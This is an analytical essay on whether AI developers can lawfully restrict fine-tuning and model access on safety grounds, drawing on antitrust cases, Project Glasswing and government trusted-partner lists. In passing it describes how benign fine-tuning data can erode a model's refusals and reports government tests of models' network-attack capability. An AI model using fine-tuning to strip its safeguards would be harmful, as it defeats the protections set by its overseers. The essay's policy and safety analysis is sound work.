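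A developer can't easily sell programming skill without hacking skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly arises as a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently. A coding start-up that wants to tune a frontier model is therefore asking for the abilities that worry the developer, even if the start-up has no interest in security.

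All of this supports restrictions that nobody has yet had to defend, since no developer publicly offers fine-tuning of models this capable.

### Have developers cried wolf?

Critics say AI developers have issued such warnings before. In a ProMarket article on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing its Claude Mythos model with selected companies, Madhavi Singh writes that AI firms have "an unfortunate history of 'crying wolf.'" OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous to release, but when it later released the model, the large-scale harms it had predicted did not follow. Singh also reports a suspicion that the secrecy around Mythos was a marketing gimmick and that security was a pretext for not sharing the model more widely.

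The history is a good reason not to take a developer's word for it. But OpenAI was predicting how people might misuse GPT-2, a text generator, whereas AISI, a government body, measured what Mythos could do. Mythos completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. That network was small and weakly defended, but eight months later models were breaking into a hardened one.

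AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level to Mythos. This makes the marketing theory less plausible, since a second company's model showed the same abilities in the same tests. But it also weakens the safety case for excluding customers, because keeping them away from one developer's model does less good when another developer has a model just as capable.

The critics have a stronger case on older models. The Decoder reported that, in AISI's tests, open-weight models matched the hacking performance that the best closed models had reached about four months earlier. In 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that this didn't predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

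If a closed model is much more than four months old, then, an attacker can probably find an open model that is about as good at hacking and fine-tune it without anyone's permission. GPT-5 was nine months old when Microsoft announced invitation-only fine-tuning for it, so preventing hacking would probably have been a weak reason for that restriction. The argument is much stronger for a new model, but it weakens as the model ages.

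### Does the danger come from the firms that are shut out?

Harm could come from a customer who intends it, from an honest customer who weakens the safeguards by accident, or from a thief who breaks into an honest customer's account. Vetting helps to a different degree in each case.

Checking customers' identities and backgrounds should deter some who intend harm, though a patient attacker could set up a respectable-looking company. These checks do little to prevent accidents, because harmless data can weaken a model's refusals whether it comes from a bank or a two-person start-up. The sensible precaution against accidents is to test the tuned model. The risk of theft depends on the customer's security, which may be weaker at a small firm, but a large firm has more employees with access and more passwords that could be stolen.

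Still, vetting can be worthwhile even if malicious customers are rare. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 intends harm, and that a check catches 90% of them but also rejects 20% of honest applicants. It then turns away about 222 honest firms for each malicious one. If fine-tuning is worth $40,000 a year to each honest firm, as it was to the smaller company in the earlier example, stopping one malicious customer costs honest firms about $8.9 million a year. A serious attack on a hospital or a bank can do more damage than that.

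In general, the check is worth its cost to honest applicants if the average harm *H* from admitting a malicious customer satisfies

$$H > \frac{f\,(1-p)\,c}{d\,p\,(1-a)}$$

where *p* is the share of applicants who are malicious, *d* the share of those the check catches, *f* the share of honest applicants it wrongly rejects, *c* the cost to each of them, and *a* the share of rejected attackers who could do the same harm with another model.

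| Check (illustrative) | Honest firms wrongly rejected | Attackers with a good alternative | Harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude check | 20% | None | $8.9 million |
| Crude check, good open models available | 20% | Half | $17.8 million |
| More accurate check | 5% | None | $2.2 million |

These numbers are invented and leave out the harm to competition, but they show why a real danger isn't always enough to justify excluding a customer. Monitoring reduces *H*, better open models raise *a*, and a more accurate check reduces *f*. A developer that uses company size as a proxy for trustworthiness will have a high *f*, and nearly all the firms it wrongly rejects will be small.

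Exclusion can also make people less safe. AISI sees the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models. A security firm that can't get the best tools in that period can't protect its clients as well.

### Professional Engineers: competition itself is not a danger

The leading U.S. case on safety as a justification for restricting competition is the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited its members from quoting prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding would push prices down, tempt engineers to do shoddy work and endanger the public.

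The trial court never decided whether bidding had led to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court thought it didn't need to. The Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition improves safety as well as price, so an argument that competition is itself unsafe is "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Act. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law, and an industry that wants one has to ask Congress.

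The ruling was about an agreement among competitors. The Court said that a single engineer could reasonably decide not to discuss price before understanding the job, and that antitrust law didn't reach such individual decisions. The ruling therefore wouldn't stop one developer from vetting its own customers, but it would be a serious obstacle if several developers agreed to keep newcomers out on the grounds that a crowded AI market is dangerous.

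In a footnote, the Court left room for more ordinary safety rules. Lower courts had upheld limits on a product's sale that protected the public, or protected the seller from liability, and had no anticompetitive effect. The Court's example was *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which a maker of hair products had stopped a distributor from selling its professional range to the general public. That is quite close to a developer selling fine-tuning only to customers who can handle it safely. But because the limits must have no anticompetitive effect, the footnote offers a developer little help when excluding a customer harms competition.

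### Hilti: a dominant firm is not the safety inspector

Hilti made nail guns that builders use to fix things to concrete and steel. It also sold the nails and the cartridges that fire them, and had 70 to 80% of the market for nails that fit its guns. When two small companies, Eurofix and Bauco, began selling compatible nails, Hilti made it hard for customers to buy its cartridges without its nails. It claimed that the rival nails were substandard and that, as a responsible manufacturer, it had a duty to protect users.

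In 1991, the EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, rejected this defence. Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and making misleading claims about them, and authorities to enforce those laws, but Hilti never asked those authorities to act. The judges held that a dominant firm should not act on its own initiative to drive out products it considers dangerous, rightly or wrongly. The authorities could have banned the nails if they had agreed with Hilti, and Hilti would have had trouble maintaining its claims if they had not. The court upheld a fine of 6 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro.

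A customer who is refused fine-tuning access could cite *Hilti*, but a developer has two good answers. First, Eurofix and Bauco made their own nails, whereas a tuned model is still largely the developer's product and runs on the developer's servers. Second, Hilti could have taken its safety concerns to an inspector, but AISI, which tests models, is a research organisation and doesn't license the people who fine-tune them. If a government began approving fine-tuning customers, a dominant developer would find it harder to reject an approved firm on safety grounds.

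### Epic v. Apple: security as a selling point

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, wanted to run its own app store on the iPhone. Apple requires iPhone apps to come through its App Store, where it reviews them. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court agreed that Apple's rules substantially harmed competition. It also accepted that security was a genuine reason for the rules, and Apple won on Epic's claim against them.

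The court treated security as something Apple sells. Surveys showed that security and privacy mattered to between 50% and 62% of iPhone buyers, and even Epic's chief executive had bought an iPhone partly for that reason. Apple was offering a different kind of product, and customers who cared more about low prices could buy an Android phone. Unlike the engineers, Apple hadn't agreed with its competitors to suppress competition.

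This reasoning applies less well to fine-tuning. Apple's rules protected the people who bought its phones, whereas a rule against dangerous fine-tuning mostly protects outsiders, such as a company whose network an attacker might break into with a tuned model. A developer could argue that business customers prefer a supplier with a clean record, or that it fears being sued. Both reasons are plausible, but the developer would need evidence for them, as Apple had with its surveys.

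Epic then had to show that Apple could achieve the same security in a substantially less restrictive way. The alternative had to be "virtually as effective" without costing significantly more. Epic pointed to Apple's own Mac computers, where users can install apps from anywhere and Apple scans many of them automatically for malware. The court found the Mac model inadequate because it had no human review. A human reviewer can notice that a noughts-and-crosses game has no reason to ask for the user's camera and health data.

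Epic also suggested that Apple could review every app and then let the app's developer sell it in any store. The court said this would "clearly" work as well for security, since it kept every part of Apple's review. Epic lost on this point only because it hadn't explained how Apple would collect payment for its technology. So security alone didn't justify making Apple's store the only one. Similarly, an AI developer could check that a customer and its tuned model are safe without asking whether the customer is a competitor. Payment would be less of a problem than it was for Apple, because the AI developer charges for fine-tuning directly.

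### Why the results differ

| | Professional Engineers | Hilti | Epic v. Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule | Competitors, by agreement | One dominant firm | One firm with market power |
| What was supposedly unsafe | Competition on price | Rivals' nails | Unreviewed apps on Apple's phones |
| Who could deal with the danger | Congress, by exempting the industry | British safety authorities | Apple's own reviewers |
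| Did the safety argument succeed? | No | No | Yes |

A developer that vets fine-tuning customers on its own is most like Apple. It is protecting its own product, has no agreement with other developers, and does the checking because nobody else does. It becomes more like Hilti if it cuts off a customer because it thinks the customer's product is dangerous, for example a coding tool that it thinks handles users' files unsafely. The developer is then objecting to another firm's product, often over a problem that a regulator could handle.

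The burden of proof also depends on where the dispute is heard. In the US, the refused customer has to prove that a milder rule would work nearly as well, and courts give businesses "wide berth" in such decisions. In the EU, a dominant developer has to justify its own conduct, although under *Android Auto* a threat to a platform's security is a valid reason for refusal. *Epic* was about restrictive contracts, however, and a plain refusal to deal is usually lawful in the US even without a safety reason, so many American cases would never reach the question of justification.

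### A test for fine-tuning

No court has set out a single test for refusing fine-tuning on safety grounds, but these cases suggest four questions:

1. **Is the risk real?** The developer should have evidence about this model and this kind of customer. AISI's results would be good evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra and poor evidence for a small model from 2024.
2. **Does the rule reduce it?** A refusal does little good if the applicant can tune an equally capable open model the same afternoon.
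3. **Would something less restrictive work?** The developer could test the tuned model before switching it on, monitor its use, or offer a weaker model. OpenAI already refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, which shows that a developer can treat risky customers differently without turning them away.
4. **Does the developer follow the rule itself?** If coding tools built on a tuned model are too dangerous to release without certain tests, the developer's own coding tool should pass the same tests.

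The third question will often be the hardest. The stricter limits that OpenAI places on high-risk accounts work partly through the model's own refusals, which fine-tuning can damage. A developer could reasonably decide that limits that work for ordinary access aren't enough for fine-tuning. Testing a tuned model also can't guarantee its safety, since the damage may appear in an area the tests didn't cover, as it did in Betley and colleagues' work.

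The fourth question comes more from common sense and EU law than from American precedent. In the US, unequal treatment would mainly be evidence that the safety reason isn't sincere. Equal treatment doesn't require identical procedures. A developer controls its own employees and computers more closely than a customer's, so it can fairly ask a customer for proof of things it already knows about itself.

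### Signs of pretext

The European Commission's reasons for doubting that Hilti was really worried about safety are a useful guide. In years of competing with the rival nails, Hilti had never complained to the authorities about them, written to their makers or given users a proper warning. It had told its salespeople not to criticise the rival nails in writing. Even on Hilti's own evidence, the nails were fine for many jobs, yet it tried to exclude them from all. The court added that Hilti had no independent studies from the time of its decision.

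For fine-tuning, the warning signs would be similar:

- The developer won't tell the applicant what is wrong or what would fix it.
- It has no tests or written assessment from before the refusal.
- Its explanation changes, as Google's did over Android Auto. A court would also be suspicious if OpenAI, which blamed falling demand for the end of self-serve fine-tuning, later gave safety as the reason.
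- The rule covers far more than the danger, for instance by stopping a translation company from tuning an old model.
- Customers that pose the same risk keep their access if they don't compete with the developer.
- The developer's own products skip the checks.

None of these is proof, because a developer may keep some criteria secret to stop attackers from evading them, and a young company may simply keep poor records. EFF (2022), a digital-rights group that supported Epic, said Apple's security argument deserved no weight because Apple applied its rules so inconsistently and opaquely. The appeals court accepted Apple's argument anyway.

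A court can also accept part of an explanation. In *Epic*, the trial judge agreed that Apple deserved some payment for its technology but did not accept that this explained a 30% commission. A judge could likewise accept that a developer needs to know who its customers are but reject a requirement that they hand over their product plans.

### Three applicants

Suppose a dominant developer sells its own coding agent and lets only approved customers fine-tune its newest model. It receives these three applications.

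| Applicant | Danger | What safety supports |
|---|---|---|
| Security firm with 15 staff and no audited controls | Real | Limits, or refusal until it fixes specific problems |
| Maker of a rival coding tool, with excellent audited security | No greater than for other approved customers | Approval on the usual terms |
| Industrial group with 40,000 staff and weak controls, which spends $50 million a year with the developer | Real, and possibly the largest of the three | The same treatment as the security firm |

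The security firm wants the model to find flaws in its clients' software. That work is hard to distinguish from an attack, and a thief who got into the firm's account would have a dangerous tool, so the developer has good reason to be careful. But the firm may have security controls even though nobody has audited them. The developer could ask for the most important ones, such as physical security keys for every login, and limit the tuned model to software that the firm's clients own. If the firm can't meet these conditions, refusal is fair for now. A permanent refusal would be much harder to justify, as would demanding a $200,000 audit when cheaper checks would do. Singh raises a similar concern about Glasswing, which included the large security company CrowdStrike and left out smaller ones.

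The rival toolmaker passes every safety check, so the developer needs some other reason to refuse it. The developer might fear distillation, but that is mostly a commercial worry, which OpenAI and SpaceX settled by agreement. Copying could become a safety problem if the rival released the copy without safeguards, but the developer would need evidence that this rival was likely to do so. In the EU, the refusal would probably be an abuse if it could weaken competition. In the US, the developer could usually refuse and say that it doesn't want to help a competitor. Falsely claiming a safety risk would gain the developer little, and the claim would be on record if the FTC investigated.

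The developer's treatment of the industrial group is the best test of whether its security concerns are sincere. The group's employees share passwords, and former contractors still have working accounts. Compensation doesn't stop an attack, though the developer may feel safer with a familiar partner that could pay for any damage. If the group gets immediate approval while the security firm waits for an audit, the developer isn't applying a security rule. It could admit both with the same limits, or require both to fix their controls first. The group has the money to do that quickly, and the developer can afford to help because $50 million a year is at stake.

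## What changes when developers act together or at a government's request?

The law is much stricter when rival developers choose their customers together than when each chooses alone, because a customer they all reject may have no other supplier. A government's involvement doesn't necessarily change this. In the US, an agreement among competitors can be illegal even if officials encouraged it.

Suppose three developers each use the crude check from the earlier example, which catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 20% of honest ones. If they decide separately and their mistakes are unrelated, all three reject the same honest firm only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they share one list of rejected firms, all three reject every honest firm that is wrongly on it.

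| Illustrative result | Three separate decisions | One shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Honest firms that nobody will serve | 0.8% | 20% |
| Malicious applicants that at least one developer accepts | 27% | 10% |

The shared list also stops more attackers, so developers could have an honest reason to want one. The real difference would be smaller than in the table, since all three developers might distrust the same small firms anyway.

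### Section 1 and Article 101

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff must prove that the firms agreed, but not that any of them has a monopoly. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without asking whether they did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against genuine business benefits.

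The agreement is often hard to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have stayed out for its own reasons. Section 1 similarly wouldn't apply if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google independently stopped start-ups from fine-tuning their models because they feared the same attackers.

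Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements, decisions by trade associations, and looser "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, the European Commission doesn't have to prove any effect. The firms can still defend the agreement by showing that it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The UK's Chapter I prohibition is nearly identical.

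In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), three large Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that competed with them and needed those accounts to do business. One of the banks argued that Akcenta was operating in Slovakia illegally. The Court of Justice held that this made no difference, because enforcing the law was a job for public authorities. It would probably reject a similar defence from AI developers that jointly cut off a customer they considered dangerous.

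### When is a boycott illegal outright?

US courts used to treat almost any group boycott as illegal per se. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a small appliance shop in San Francisco accused the chain store next door of getting leading manufacturers and distributors to refuse to supply the shop. Shoppers could buy the same brands at hundreds of other shops, so the public hardly suffered. The Supreme Court still let the claim proceed because the victim's small size did not excuse a boycott.

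The Court became more cautious in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A bulk-buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest had expelled one member, Pacific, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative, but it lost its share of the profits. The Court reasoned that a cooperative needs membership rules to work, so courts can't assume that expelling a member will almost always harm competition. They should condemn an expulsion outright only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something its competitors need. Otherwise, the rule of reason applies.

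In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the per se rule against boycotts covers only agreements among direct competitors. The rule doesn't cover a deal between one supplier and one customer to drop another supplier, even if their reasons are bad.

A joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to let a start-up fine-tune their models would meet some of these conditions. The three compete directly, and by Menlo's figures they receive 95% of business spending on model access. But they could argue that the start-up doesn't need their models, because it can fine-tune an open-weight one. A court might then weigh the boycott's effects on competition instead of condemning it outright. No developers are publicly known to have made such an agreement.

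### Project Glasswing

The best-known arrangement of this general kind concerns access to a model, not fine-tuning. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let selected organizations use it to defend important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

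The model had found thousands of serious security flaws within weeks, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The partners were to share information and best practices with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised that within 90 days it would publish what it had learned.

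Singh points out that OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and smaller security companies were missing, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided what counted as critical infrastructure. Anthropic made its criteria clearer in June, when it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The number of people an attack could affect is a sensible measure of danger, but it favours large firms because few start-ups have software that so many people depend on.

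On October 6, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its Cyber Verification Program, which security teams can apply to join. According to Anthropic's help page, any organization with an API or enterprise account can apply for any of the program's three levels of access, and independent researchers can apply for one. Small security firms therefore had to wait six months for an open application process, a long time in a field where open-weight models can catch up in four months.

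### Boycott, or one supplier choosing its customers?

Singh argues that Glasswing is "clearly" concerted action and risks being a concerted refusal to deal, which could be illegal per se. For example, Google can use Anthropic's Mythos model to secure its browser while competing browser makers wait. If Anthropic later releases the model to everyone, including attackers, those competitors may be more vulnerable than Google. CrowdStrike also gains an advantage over smaller security firms. Singh also worries that 40 powerful companies sharing technical information in private could start to coordinate in other ways.

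Every Glasswing partner agreed to Anthropic's terms, but a boycott claim requires an agreement to exclude someone, and there is no public evidence of one. Anthropic built the model and announced who would get it. Nobody has shown that Google or CrowdStrike could veto a new member or asked Anthropic to exclude one. Even such a request might not prove an agreement. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a supplier that drops a dealer after other dealers complain has not necessarily agreed with them to do so. The plaintiff needs evidence that tends to rule out an independent decision.

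Anthropic's June announcement gives Singh's theory a little support. The company wrote that it had expanded the program after "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, others in the security industry and the US government, so the partners may have had some say in admissions. But the program roughly quadrupled in two months, which would be unusual for a boycott.

*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) shows what evidence would change the answer. The retailer persuaded at least ten toy makers to stop selling popular toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each toy maker agreed only because its competitors were agreeing too, and an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of an illegal boycott. Singh would have a strong case if several large security companies had joined Glasswing on condition that Anthropic kept out their smaller rivals, each knowing that the others had set the same condition.

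The information exchange is an agreement among competitors, because CrowdStrike competes with Palo Alto Networks and Google competes with Microsoft. A court would normally weigh it under the rule of reason. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Singh's worry would be more serious if the partners discussed their product plans, or if their best practices became a standard that outsiders had to meet but had not helped write.

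Anthropic may also have its own reason to exclude small security firms. It sells Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes and now runs on Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A security company that fails Anthropic's vetting may have to compete with an Anthropic product built on the model it can't use. But excluding that company would be a single firm's refusal to deal, which US law usually allows.

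### Asking the Justice Department first

Singh proposes a business review letter, in which the Justice Department's Antitrust Division tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. Singh suggests that the Division could use this process to limit how long Glasswing's exclusivity lasts and to restrict the information exchange to security. It could also check that partners use the model only to protect their systems, not to improve the products they sell.

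A favourable letter doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing, or the Division from changing its mind. According to its rules, though, the Division has never brought a criminal case against a firm that obtained a favourable letter after full disclosure. The usual complaint is that letters take too long for a fast-moving industry. Singh replies that the Division issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers needed to work together. In March 2020, it promised to answer such requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

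The Division reviews only *proposed* conduct, and Glasswing was already running when Singh wrote, a problem she doesn't discuss. Anthropic could still have asked about later steps, such as the June expansion. A letter would be more useful to several developers that hadn't yet adopted a common standard for fine-tuning customers, because they would face the greatest risk under Section 1 and the Division could review their plan before anyone lost access.

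### The government's customer lists

In June 2026, the US government began to influence the choice of customers. On June 2, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to the most capable models and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get a model before its general release. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order did not authorize mandatory licensing.

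About ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

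The same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 unnamed customers. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says OpenAI did so at the government's request and told the government which partners were taking part. The press more bluntly described this as access only for customers the administration had approved. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

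Both lists were short-lived in their original form. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 came back only for selected US organizations. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, after the administration approved it. The 20 customers therefore had a 13-day head start, which matters little to a hospital but could matter to a coding tool because users move to new models quickly.

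In mid-July, CNBC reported that a new program called Gold Eagle would give officials the final say over the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House called participation "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed. In August, leading developers agreed to a framework for government review that the administration didn't plan to publish. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), companies that weren't invited to the meetings didn't know what the framework contained. Outsiders also didn't know who would count as a trusted partner. By December, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to organizations that pass its own verification programs, and its public description doesn't mention government approval.

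All these lists controlled who could use a model, and none is known to have granted permission to fine-tune one. But officials could easily extend the same method to fine-tuning. A start-up rejected from a secret list would then have even less chance of finding out why than one that Microsoft hadn't invited to tune GPT-5.

### Does official approval protect the developers?

In the US, informal government approval gives competitors who act together almost no protection from antitrust law. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought up surplus petrol from small refiners to keep prices from collapsing. Federal officials knew about the purchases, and the companies argued that the government had encouraged them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the companies' convictions. Even if officials had "winked at" the scheme, the companies had no immunity because they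 hadn't used the formal process Congress had set out for obtaining it.

A developer that showed its own customer list to the government would have little to worry about under Section 1, since it hasn't agreed anything with a competitor. The danger would come if officials brought several developers together and they agreed on one list. The June order created a voluntary framework and gave nobody immunity from antitrust law, so the developers couldn't rely on it as a defence. They would be safer following a binding order, because a court is unlikely to punish a firm for doing what federal law requires. Even then, the protection would cover only what the order requires. The Commerce Department excluded foreign nationals, for example, and shutting out everyone else was Anthropic's decision. (It was a practical one, since the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.)

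Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can give firms a defence against antitrust claims for a voluntary agreement that serves national defence. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose. A shared list of fine-tuning customers might qualify if it protected critical infrastructure, but a secret request from officials wouldn't be enough.

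In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that Articles 101 and 102 don't apply if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or leaves firms no room to compete. If the law merely encourages the conduct, the firms remain responsible. A firm can be liable even if the law leaves it little room. In *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), the German regulator had reviewed the company's prices and found no unlawful squeeze on its competitors, but the Court upheld the company's fine because it could still have raised its retail prices to avoid a squeeze.

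Under EU law, a request from the US government would not excuse developers that agreed to exclude a European start-up. A binding US order might help them more, though the leading EU cases are about the laws of member states. UK law exempts agreements that firms make to comply with a legal requirement, and ministers can exempt other agreements for exceptional reasons of public policy. They did this during the pandemic so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies.

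### The dispute over an exemption

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

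These proposals were about the pace of development, not customers, but a loosely worded safety waiver could also protect talks about which firms may fine-tune models. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". An expensive vetting standard that every leading developer adopted, with immunity from lawsuits, would fit that description well.

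On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to the companies replacing individual responsibility with "collective restraint", but not to each company slowing down by itself.

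Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the *Buist* case rests on the companies' public statements. Other leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, and the plaintiffs treat this as an agreement. This evidence looks weak under *Twombly*, because each leader could have welcomed the idea independently. OpenAI had also been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but talking isn't the same as agreeing to restrain competition. A start-up on a shared blacklist would have a much better case than the *Buist* plaintiffs, because the list would be evidence of an agreement and the start-up could point to the sales it lost.

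The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November, and most rejected an antitrust exemption. Many wanted official guidance instead, such as business review letters. One doubted that authorities could weigh safety against competition after the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers*. Another warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications", according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that the companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

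Older cases support Miller, at least for some kinds of cooperation. In *Cement Manufacturers v. United States* (1925), cement makers warned one another about contractors who ordered more cement than their jobs needed in order to exploit fixed prices. The Supreme Court allowed this because each company still made its own decisions. But in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), gas companies refused to supply gas for any heater that lacked their trade association's seal of approval. The maker of a rejected heater claimed that its competitors had influenced the tests, and the Court let its boycott claim proceed.

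| What developers might do together (hypothetical) | Likely treatment in the US | Likely treatment in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about specific attacks, then decide separately | Usually lawful | Usually lawful if limited to what security requires |
| Write a common safety standard that any customer can meet | Weighed; risky if competitors control the tests | Usually lawful if open, transparent and optional |
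| Agree not to serve anyone who fails the standard | Weighed, or illegal outright if they have market power | Probably illegal unless they can justify it |
| Agree to cut off named competitors | Probably illegal outright | Illegal by object |

Anthropic's plans for a shared framework, announced on June 30, mostly belong in the first two rows. The company said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and a shared playbook for responding to them. The scale restricts nobody, but the playbook would be riskier if it required every company to suspend the same customer.

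Developers might be most tempted to share a blacklist of firms that copy their models by distillation. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs, and kept a card index of the shops that wouldn't cooperate. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, and would have been illegal even if the copying had been against the law. Each developer can sue or stop supplying a customer that breaks its terms, but under that ruling developers can't safely agree to punish the customer together.

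## What rules could keep safety vetting from protecting incumbents?

Congress could forbid AI developers to treat similar customers differently, or a developer could design its own vetting to screen only for danger. The law could cover an existing vetted fine-tuning service, but it would have trouble making a developer start one. A developer's own safeguards could be more precise, but they depend on its willingness to keep them.

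### The neutrality proposal

In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan published a sample bill for Congress. They took the idea from net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company shouldn't favour some internet traffic over the rest. They modelled the main rule on the Communications Act of 1934, which governs American telephone companies.

That rule forbids any "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in prices, access, speed, usage limits, reliability or available model versions. It also covers customers that the developer owns, invests in or partners with. OpenAI could keep its stake in Harvey, for example, but would have to offer similar legal start-ups the same terms. Developers could still sell better service at a higher price if the difference was reasonable.

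The bill also bans several specific practices:

- bundling a model with a product that customers don't need in order to use it;
- favouring affiliated firms when computing power is short;
- charging customers for switching models or using several at once;
- using non-public information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

The bundling ban may be too broad. Read literally, it could outlaw a flat-rate Claude subscription that includes Claude Code.

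Developers would have to post their prices and discounts online, along with their policies on refusing service and who gets priority. Microsoft would probably have to explain how it decides whom to invite to fine-tune GPT-5. One drawback of posting every discount is that rival developers could see and match one another's prices.

Unlike the existing EU and UK regimes, the bill has no threshold for size or market power. It also defines a foundation model so loosely that a small company's spam filter might count as one.

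The exceptions let a developer refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls, or that appear on US sanctions, export-control or security lists. Another exception, for misuse and security incidents, is misworded. It provides that nothing in the bill *requires* a developer to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this frees developers from a duty to protect anyone, but the report's main text makes clear that the exception was meant to let them refuse dangerous customers. Congress could fix the clause by changing a few words. Even without the fix, a developer could argue that a customer with poor security isn't "similarly situated" to one with good security.

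### Would it reach fine-tuning?

The bill doesn't mention fine-tuning, and Ramzanali and Rajan mostly discuss ordinary requests to a model. But the main rule covers "services for or in connection with" a developer's customers, which probably includes a fine-tuning service the developer already sells. Microsoft would then need a good reason to invite one coding start-up and turn away a similar one.

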